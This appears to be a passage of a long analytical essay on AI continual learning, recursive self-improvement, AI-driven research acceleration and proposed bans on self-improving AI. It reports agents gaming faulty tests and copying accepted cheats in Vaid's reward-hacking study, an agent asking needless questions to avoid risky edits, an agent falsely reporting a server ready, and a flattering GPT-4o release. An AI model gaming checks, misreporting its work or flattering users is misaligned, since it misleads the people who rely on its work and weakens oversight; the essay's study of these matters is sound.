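The model also assumes that meeting a problem is enough to learn it. In practice, a copy has to notice that something went wrong, find out what it should have done and store a lesson that other copies can use. Noisy user feedback makes the first two steps unreliable, and storing the lesson through training may take many examples.

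If it takes 100 examples to train a lesson into the weights, the effect is the same as having a hundredth as many copies. Compared with a pool that needs only one example, this pool learns a tenth as many problems at *s* = 2 and about 1/66 as many at *s* = 1.1. Sample efficiency therefore matters most where the tail is longest, because rare problems provide few examples.

### What search engines gain from their users

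Search engines have learned from people's clicks for decades. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps, using Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same queries with different amounts of data on past searches. People then rated the results without knowing where they came from.

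For popular queries, the results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, they were still improving at 100%. Each query in the rarest group came up only about once a week. So Patel's diminishing returns set in early for common queries, while the long-tail reply holds for most of the traffic. But Cliqz was small, so these findings don't show how much an engine with far more data would still gain.

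Microsoft's Bing provides evidence at a larger scale. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 new search terms on Bing for a year. They used changes in the top-ranked result to estimate how past searches improved the ranking. Each time the number of searches for a term doubled, the chance that users would click the top result rose by a roughly constant amount, on average about half a percentage point. They estimate that with Google's data, Bing's click rate for the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The economists acknowledge that this estimate depends on strong assumptions, but it suggests that a very large data advantage can produce a small advantage in quality.

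Allcott and colleagues also tested the next part of the loop, in which better results attract more users. A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary search results for some participants. Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When they combined the two links in a model of the market, feedback from users to data to quality and back to users strengthened the effects of policy changes on market share by only about 1%, far less than a runaway would require.

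In this study, habit and users' mistaken beliefs about Bing mattered much more than data, so Google's share of about 90% doesn't prove that a data advantage can last. Removing both would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%, whereas giving Bing Google's data would barely change its share. People may respond more strongly to the quality of an AI agent than to that of a search engine, because an agent's failure at an afternoon's work is harder to ignore than a badly ordered list of links.

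Smaller search engines can sometimes benefit from borrowing a market leader's data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studies one in China that used the leader's search suggestions. According to Klein and colleagues, the click rate on its suggestions fell by a modest 4.6% when it lost that access.

Machine learning estimates of how much more data helps depend heavily on how much data the researchers started with. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) reports that models of user behaviour gained little from raw records beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of history. *Echo* (2026) describes a code model trained on users' changes to AI output. The model's performance kept rising between 30,000 and 200,000 examples, apart from some outliers, but that range may be too small to show where the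 returns level off.

### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

Meta has run something close to the full loop with a language model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public release, Meta selected user conversations and had people judge the replies. It used those judgements, along with signals such as whether the user carried on chatting, to train the next version.

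Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, but the gains did not grow steadily. Version 11 raised "engagement depth", a measure of how much active users used the product, by 18.2% (about 0.24 doublings). Version 12 lowered it by 2.9% (−0.04), and version 14 raised it by 11.2% (0.15). Some of the improvement also came from new features, such as letting the characters send pictures. How much people use a chatbot is also a poor guide to whether it would do a job better.

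Version 12 failed because training had pushed it too far towards what an automatic judge preferred. The judge preferred Version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% on internal testers' conversations. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. This limits how much the company can safely learn from one round of experience, however many users it has.

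The team also found that training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement depth than using prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Old experience loses some of its value as the model changes. A huge archive is therefore less of an advantage to a company than its size suggests, though having the most users today still helps.

More users also don't guarantee more varied experience. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study platforms that learn only from the people who choose them. Each platform improves for its existing users and becomes less attractive to everyone else, so it gets even less data from the people it serves badly. They call this the "overspecialization trap" and show that it can leave a model performing arbitrarily badly across the whole population, even when a good model exists.

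Their remedy is for a company to query its rivals' models and learn from the answers. In their analysis, this works if the rivals are informative enough, for example if one is a known market leader. Imitation can give a company some of the benefit of its rivals' users, which fits Patel's expectation that leads will be hard to keep.

### What can go into the pool

Much of the most useful experience is confidential. Meta filters out information that could identify people or organisations before it uses conversations for training. An entertainment chatbot probably loses little this way, but the names and terms of a deal may be most of what a law firm's assistant could learn from it. Even with the names removed, the firm wouldn't want opposing lawyers to learn its negotiating tactics from a shared model.

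Lessons can also conflict, such as when one office books software subscriptions under IT costs and another under office supplies. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that knowledge of how a particular organisation works can't be "stuffed into a shared training run".

Conflicting judgements are less of a problem when the question has a common answer. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the same pairs of chatbot replies. They trained one reward model on all the judgements, including contradictory ones, and another only on unanimous judgements. The disagreements largely averaged out. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the first model was right 70.6% of the time and the second 70.9%, up from 66.8% before this training.

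Averaging would not help the two offices, because each is right about its own accounts. The pool should instead learn to look up the local rule before booking a subscription. The rules can stay in each office's notes or in a separate adapter. This solves the conflict, but much of what the copies learn then never reaches the pool.

Combining the updates that different copies have made to their weights can fail even when each update works on its own. For example, a tiny network might output the product of two weights, both equal to 1, when the correct output is 2. One copy learns to produce 2 by doubling the first weight, and another by doubling the second. If a developer adds both changes to one network, it outputs 4. If the developer averages the two copies' weights instead, both weights become 1.5 and the output is 2.25. Real networks have billions of weights that interact in more complicated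 ways, so two good updates may or may not be compatible.

Developers can avoid this by pooling the experience first and then training one model on all of it, as Cursor and Meta do. In a reply quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Kokotajlo expects early continual learning to resemble this approach, with developers adding a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, using a growing share of data from real work. He calls this a "janky" solution that something more elegant would later replace. Millidge's hive mind also avoids the problem, because a central model can learn from the specialists' behaviour instead of adding up their weights. Both approaches require the developer to gather the experience in one place, so confidentiality remains an obstacle.

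### Shared faults

Pooling what many copies learn can spread bad habits as easily as good ones. Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking needless questions, and this habit was in the one model that all its users shared. Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other while they work, without any change to their weights.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

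Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each program in the record as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Whether a cheat was labeled accepted or rejected affected how often other agents cheated, but some still cheated after seeing a rejected one. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why some copied it even after it was rejected.

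Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Every agent could see the latest code, unlabelled, of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty.

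The habit did not always last. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Behavior also differed greatly between models, and most of the experiments used only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

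These agents had fixed weights and learned from one another in use, so the experiments did not test pooling through training. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a training set. A developer choosing examples for the next update would naturally favour work that had passed the checks, which could include accepted cheats. If the update taught the model to cheat, every copy would have the fault at once. The developer could repair every copy with a single update, but only after somebody noticed the fault.

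## When a system improves its own learning

Ten thousand copies of an invoice assistant can pool their lessons and get much better at filing invoices without getting better at learning. If the assistant needed a hundred examples to learn its last rule, it will need about a hundred for the next. But suppose it helps design a training method that needs only ten. Every later lesson would then take fewer examples, including the lessons that might lead to an even better method.

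*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving agents, uses "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and selects changes to a system. Improvement is recursive only if the improver gets better too. An agent can improve over many rounds while its improver stays the same, and those gains don't show that it has become better at producing further gains.

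### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, which he said would result in an "intelligence explosion".

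Good's premises support the claim that each machine could build a better successor, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. If each design is harder to improve than the last, the machines may need all their extra intelligence just to keep up with the growing difficulty, and the gains could shrink like those of the assistant that never passes ten doublings. An intelligence explosion requires the machines' ability to grow faster than the difficulty of improving their designs.

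### When growth speeds up

Economists who study research have a formula for this contest. Up to a constant factor, the growth rate of software quality is *L*^λ × *A*^(−β), where:

- *A* is the quality of AI software, measured by how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computation, *A* has doubled.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
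- λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The value is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the same researchers slow down by a factor of 2^β.

When people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. If AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1.

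The growth rate determines how many doublings each month brings, so this is also the condition for a feedback ratio above one. If λ/β is exactly 1, every month adds the same number of doublings. If it is below 1, the monthly gains eventually shrink in roughly the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the system still improves without limit, but more and more slowly.

Some numbers help. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. That is one doubling of *A* every 4.6 months. If AI systems took over all the research at that pace, the formula would give these doubling times, in months:

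| λ | β | λ/β | 1st doubling | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

In the top row, the times add up to less than six years no matter how many doublings there are. No physical system could fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so the formula must fail at some point, but we can't tell from the formula where that point is.

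Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. That range includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes. It is hard to narrow because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time for years, so their separate effects are difficult to measure.

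### Chips and experiments

The formula has no term for computing power. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips. If a thousand AI researchers are already waiting to use the same cluster, adding another thousand will mostly make the wait longer. More efficient software does let many experiments run with less computing power. But some effects appear only in the largest models, and testing those requires the largest cluster a company has.

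Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build the objection into their forecast. They start from the observation that computing power and the length of the tasks AI can complete had both grown at constant rates since 2019. In their model, investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress, so better software alone can't cause runaway growth. The model shows that this view is consistent with the history but doesn't test it, because the model rules out the alternative by assumption.

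The computation used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, but Patel argued in his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that limits on chips, electricity and money would end growth at that rate around 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where he expected the easy ideas to run out.

Research may have bottlenecks other than experiments. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every result takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the number of results and the amount of code. Code rose eightfold, so at least one of these assumptions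 is wrong.

Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. In a common model where coding can partly replace other work, the gain would be the square root of eight, or about 2.8. He says others at METR disagree. The weak point is the assumption that code kept its value. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

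### Agents that rewrite their own software

Small experiments can show whether later rounds of self-improvement produce larger gains than earlier ones. In three papers from November 2026, agents rewrote parts of their own harness while the weights stayed fixed.

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the 9,288 files of a fictional law firm. The agent could change its instructions, skills and memory, including notes on how its learning had gone. Its model, tools and control logic stayed the same. In each of five rounds, it attempted 150 practice tasks, diagnosed its failures, edited its files and kept the edits that passed a check. The researchers then tested it on 100 other tasks, where an answer had to satisfy every item on a checklist to pass.

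In one test question, the agent had to find the firm's latest signed deal with a "no-shop" covenant, in which a seller promises not to look for other buyers. Before learning, the agent accepted only clauses headed "No-Shop". Afterwards it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it restricted, and found a later deal. This skill is useful for legal work, but it doesn't obviously help the agent learn its next skill.

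The table shows the share of test tasks that the agent completed with each of two models, starting after the agent had read the files and practised on questions of its own.

| Round | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Change in points | Qwen3.8-Flash | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | – | 34% | – |
| 1 | 48% | +15 | 46% | +12 |
| 2 | 55% | +7 | 43% | −3 |
| 3 | 43% | −12 | 46% | +3 |
| 4 | 52% | +9 | 39% | −7 |
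| 5 | 48% | −4 | 40% | +1 |

With both models, scores rose most in the first round and fluctuated without a clear trend after the second. The paper's headline result of 55% is the highest score from any round. A user who chose the version with the best practice score would have taken the fifth round's, which completed 48% of the test tasks. With only 100 tasks, chance can easily move a score by several points, but these results show no sign that the agent's notes on its own learning made later rounds more productive.

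In *GUARD*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) let the agent change a little more of the improver. Their agent rewrites its playbook of instructions and skills, and the prompts it uses to propose further changes. The weights, the method of reviewing attempts and the rule for accepting edits stay fixed. An edit is accepted only if its gains outweigh the damage to tasks the agent could already do.

They tested the agent on streams of tasks that changed type without warning. Its average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 73.2%, with gains of 2.1 points in the first stage, 0.3 in the second and 0.9 in the third. In a separate three-stage test with calendar software, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 80.8%. The whole gain came from the playbook that the agent adopted in the first stage, and the agent accepted no edits after that. The 80.8% was the best result from five configurations that the team tried on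 the same test tasks, and the average across the five was 77.1%.

GUARD's average accuracy didn't fall at any of the 12 task changes. Each of the four rival methods lost accuracy at between 3 and 8 of them, and one finished two points below where it started. When Zhang and colleagues removed the acceptance rule in another experiment, accuracy dropped by about ten points. The loop's stability therefore depends heavily on a rule that people wrote and the agent can't alter.

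The best evidence that a system's experience of improving itself helps it improve later comes from *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The AI that edits the harness has a memory that the agent doing the tasks can't access. For each recurring problem, this memory lists the edits the editor tried, the reasons for them, and their predicted and actual effects. The harness and the memory change, while the weights and the procedure for finding edits stay fixed.

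Yu, Xia and colleagues evolved a harness on one set of coding tasks for ten rounds, then continued for ten more on a much harder set, once with the record and once without it. They repeated the whole experiment ten times. Average success on the harder tasks rose from 18.4% to 19.3% without the record and to 21.7% with it, so the record more than tripled the gain. It helped in nine of the ten pairs of runs, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

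One case suggests how the history helped. The editor had inherited a rule that stopped the agent from declaring a job finished too early. The history showed that the rule was there because an agent had announced that a server was ready without ever creating the user's account. With this history, the editor kept the rule and added new checks. Without it, the editor tightened the rule and then had to repair it twice because the agent could no longer finish jobs. It also mistook the rule for one it had written itself.

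So the improver got better, but this isn't evidence that its improvement accelerated. In one of two runs that the team followed round by round, at least three of the four extra successes had appeared by the second of ten rounds. In the other, at least five of the eleven extra successes had appeared by the fifth.

A stronger editor also made little difference. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash in that role, the gain on unseen tasks rose from 4.4 to 5.5 points with one starting harness and hardly changed with another. Newer models improved results far more than evolved harnesses did. With the original harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.8% of one set of coding tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 70.2%. Evolving the harness added at most 7 points for any model in the series.

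Large gains don't require a better improver either. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the loop in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* "bounded" because it changes only the agent's memory system. The model, the acceptance test and the AI that diagnoses failures stay fixed. The loop still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on simulated retail customer service from 58.3% to 76.1%.

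None of these experiments found a feedback ratio that stayed above one. They may be a poor guide to how a larger loop would behave, though, because better instructions can produce only limited gains when the weights never change.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

At an AI company, the loop can include the weights, because today's models help build the next ones. The most direct evidence about this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

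METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

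METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress went from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. This weakens the view that algorithms can improve only as fast as training computation grows, but it does not address whether the supply of chips for experiments limits progress.

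A doubling of speed means the feedback ratio was above one for a while, but a new method can also raise the speed once and then leave it there. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the leading models' progress may have doubled in speed twice. A new way of training seems a more likely cause of the first doubling than AI systems doing research.

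Progress can speed up temporarily while AI takes over research from people. As AI's share of the work grows, *L* can rise much faster than *A*, which speeds up progress even if λ/β is below 1. Once AI does nearly all the research, that source of growth is gone, and what happens next depends on the two exponents. A speed-up during the handover is therefore weak evidence about whether it will continue.

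Others read the same report with more alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends on the compounding, which a single doubling can't establish. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

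Anthropic has its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that July's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

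### Whether users played a part

A speed-up like Anthropic's doesn't require a released model to learn from its users. A model with fixed weights can still help with research by writing code and running experiments for the company's staff. If a company did want to train on records of AI research, the most useful ones would come from its own researchers.

Customers may still have contributed indirectly. Estimates of software progress usually include anything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less computation, including better training data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the view that these gains come more from better data than from better algorithms. If some of that data came from customers' sessions, part of the apparent progress in algorithms was learning from users between releases, though outsiders can't tell how much.

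### Which comes first

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both expect AI to automate AI research before it can learn on the job as well as people do, which would make continual learning a product of recursive improvement rather than its cause. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass human programmers around early 2028 and flexible learning on the job to follow within the year.

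Research would have to run at more than four times its normal speed for most of a year for an advance that would otherwise arrive in 2032 to arrive by the end of 2028. At twice the earlier speed, which is METR's estimate, the same four years of work would take two years.

In his essay, Tom Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow. He argues that AI systems mostly become good at what they can practise. According to one supplier of training environments, an engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. AI companies have plenty of material for practising programming, because a program is itself text, but for most other work they have only descriptions of the work and advice on how to do it.

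Reed's example is the board game *Dominion*. A model that has read a lot of strategy advice can write persuasively about the game without being able to win it. Negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company is similar, since nobody has recorded the steps in a form that a model could practise on. He argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because it only lets a model learn more from each example, and these tasks have no examples to learn from.

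He also doubts that a company could simulate what is missing. Automated researchers would have to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and automatic judges make mistakes even in programming. Reed notes that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test. In a market, the information needed may not exist until people have made their choices. So an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its tests but do poorly outside them.

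The harness experiments contain a small example of this. One text-classification harness in Yu, Xia and colleagues' study gained 6.4 points on unseen examples of the kind it had evolved on. It then scored 72.9% on new datasets, where the version that had never evolved scored 75.7%. After further rounds of evolution on those datasets, with the record of past edits, it scored 77.9%.

The sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index counts against Reed's view, since it suggests that training between releases can improve a good deal of work outside programming. He could answer that freelance projects with complete briefs are unusually easy to turn into practice tasks.

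The strongest reply to Reed is that an isolated AI wouldn't need to know every job in advance if it could invent a very efficient way of learning and then pick up each job on arrival. He answers that nobody can tell which learning method is better without trying them on a varied set of real problems. That seems too strong a claim. A company can measure how quickly a model learns from unfamiliar material, as Asawa and colleagues did with databases, and it can invent many more tests of that kind. Reed's doubt has more force for real workplaces such as a hospital or a ministry, because a method that does best on invented problems might not do best there.

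Both sides would expect AI research to speed up early, because it is one of the few jobs that an AI company can let its models practise without any customers. Even an excellent learner would have to wait for a court to rule or a patient to recover. METR's estimate can't settle the disagreement, because it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where both sides expect fast progress. Better evidence would be a similar acceleration in work that takes months to succeed or fail.

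## Whether recursive improvement justifies a ban on learning after release

Recursive self-improvement became a political issue in September 2026. During the UN General Assembly, three AI policy groups (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect) published their *Statement on RSI 2026*, urging countries to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

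Recursive self-improvement and learning after release only partly overlap, so whether a rule against the first would also stop the second depends on the rule's wording.

### What the proposals would forbid

The oldest proposal comes from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI to copy or improve itself, or to build new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule depends only on whether people take part, regardless of what the system learns or where it stores what it learns.

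Cursor retrains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions about every five hours. Its engineers built the process, chose its reward and can stop it, so it probably passes the test. But the wording doesn't specify whether they must approve every update or can approve the process once. An agent that writes itself a memory file without asking anyone might fail the test if the wording is read literally, though the scientists were presumably not worried about minor notes, such as one on software subscriptions.

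*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), this means that no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A programmer could still use GitHub Copilot to correct typos or write trivial functions, but could not have a language model train itself by optimising its own weights.

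According to the critique, probably no one could draw this line. For example, a function that searches for the best training settings is trivial to write but may improve a model a good deal. ControlAI replied in an online discussion that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. A reader then pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

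The rule would also divide existing products oddly. Cursor Tab learns from key presses, with no obvious role for a second AI, so it might be legal. Meituan's customer-service agent would probably be illegal, because an outside model finds its mistakes and writes the corrections. And it would forbid much of the work AI companies already do, because coding agents now write so much of their software.

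The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's motive is its belief that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). The treaty defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's weights, so updating the weights to learn from users counts. Prompting does not count as a training method, and memory files presumably wouldn't either, because they reach the model through its prompt.

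The draft then limits training runs by the number of operations they use. Anyone may train with fewer than 10²² operations, which would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. Above that, the developer must hand over the code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ operations, and no run may exceed 10²⁴.

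Training takes about six operations per weight per token. If a model uses 30 billion weights for each token and learns from 5 billion tokens in a five-hour cycle, each update takes roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²² that needs permission. (The number of weights is invented, and Cursor gives only "billions" for the tokens.) Twelve such updates, or two and a half days' worth, would together pass 10²², and the total would pass 10²³ in just over three weeks. The draft's definition of a training run doesn't settle whether a chain of updates counts as one run. A company could learn from its users for years without inspection if each update counts separately, but it would have to stop within a month if they count together.

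American legislators have proposed broader and vaguer rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, but that the bill had little chance in the outgoing, Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* mentions draft bills the group has written for both countries.

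The Sanders–Casar summary doesn't mention learning after release, but its definition might cover it. The definition includes any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. A model that could learn almost any job within weeks might fit that description as soon as it was released.

Congressman Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to a ban on learning after release. According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. If "self-improving" means any model whose weights change through use, the ban would apply to Composer. If it means AI that does AI research, the ban would apply to the leading laboratories but might not apply to Composer.

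The table compares these rules with a plain ban on weight updates from use, which none of the other proposals spells out.

| Rule | Updates every five hours | Memory file | Retraining on user logs between releases | Frozen model doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Legal if people approve | Unclear | Legal | Legal if people approve and take part |
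| No major role for AI in improving AI | Depends on how much of the work AI does | Unclear | Depends on how much of the work AI does | Illegal |
| Limits on training computation | Legal unless updates count together | Legal | Depends on the size of the run | Legal in itself, but much of the research would be illegal |
| Pause on advanced AI, then no superintelligence | Unclear | Probably legal | Unclear | Illegal during the pause if it develops advanced AI |
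| No weight updates from use | Illegal | Legal | Depends on the wording | Legal |

### Do gains from use feed further gains?

A supporter of the plain ban could argue for it in three steps:

1. Learning from use produces gains that feed further gains.
2. These gains will come faster than people can check them.
3. A ban on learning after release would break the loop.

Live products give the first premise little support so far. The gains their makers have published are small, uneven or one-off, and getting better at customer service does not make a model better at learning. The premise is more plausible for coding agents such as Composer. Some of its users presumably build AI systems, so what it learns from them could help someone write a better training program. But even when agents were allowed to rewrite their own instructions and memory, researchers did not find a feedback ratio that stayed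 above one.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result. People worry that a more capable system might not share their goals, and an AI considering a more capable version of itself faces much the same problem. If he is right, some systems might decline to improve themselves. That would matter for an AI acting on its own initiative, but Cursor runs Composer's training and changes its weights every few hours, whatever Composer might prefer. Salib thinks that if AIs are reluctant to improve themselves, governments should pay more attention to the other risks of AI.

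A supporter of a ban can also argue from improvement that has a limit. At a feedback ratio of 0.8, the invoice assistant from earlier never gains more than ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, but that much improvement in a more dangerous ability would still be alarming if it arrived before anyone had tested for it. The case for a ban then depends largely on how fast people can test for such gains.

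### Could oversight keep up?

Thorough outside checks take much longer than the fastest updates. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a company that updates its model every five hours would release about 370 versions in that time. But most of those versions would differ very little from the one before, and automatic tests can check each one before release, as Cursor's and Meituan's already do.

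Such tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users because its tests didn't check for flattery, and that was a single ordinary update with no recursive improvement involved. So the second premise has some truth in it, but tests can miss faults well before gains begin to accelerate.

Oversight is probably weakest inside the AI companies. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a statement from the office of the US congressman George Whitesides, points out that the companies' most advanced systems are not always public. It adds that the government has no reliable way to track how fast these systems are taking over AI research. If AI systems are improving faster than people can oversee them, this is more likely to be happening inside the companies than in a released product that millions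 of people use and report problems with.

### Would a ban break the loop?

A ban on learning after release would not restrict that internal work. A company can have a frozen model write training code and run experiments, use the results to train a successor, then freeze the successor and use it to develop the next one. No model in this loop has to learn after release, or even be on sale. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research, and all of that help could continue under the ban.

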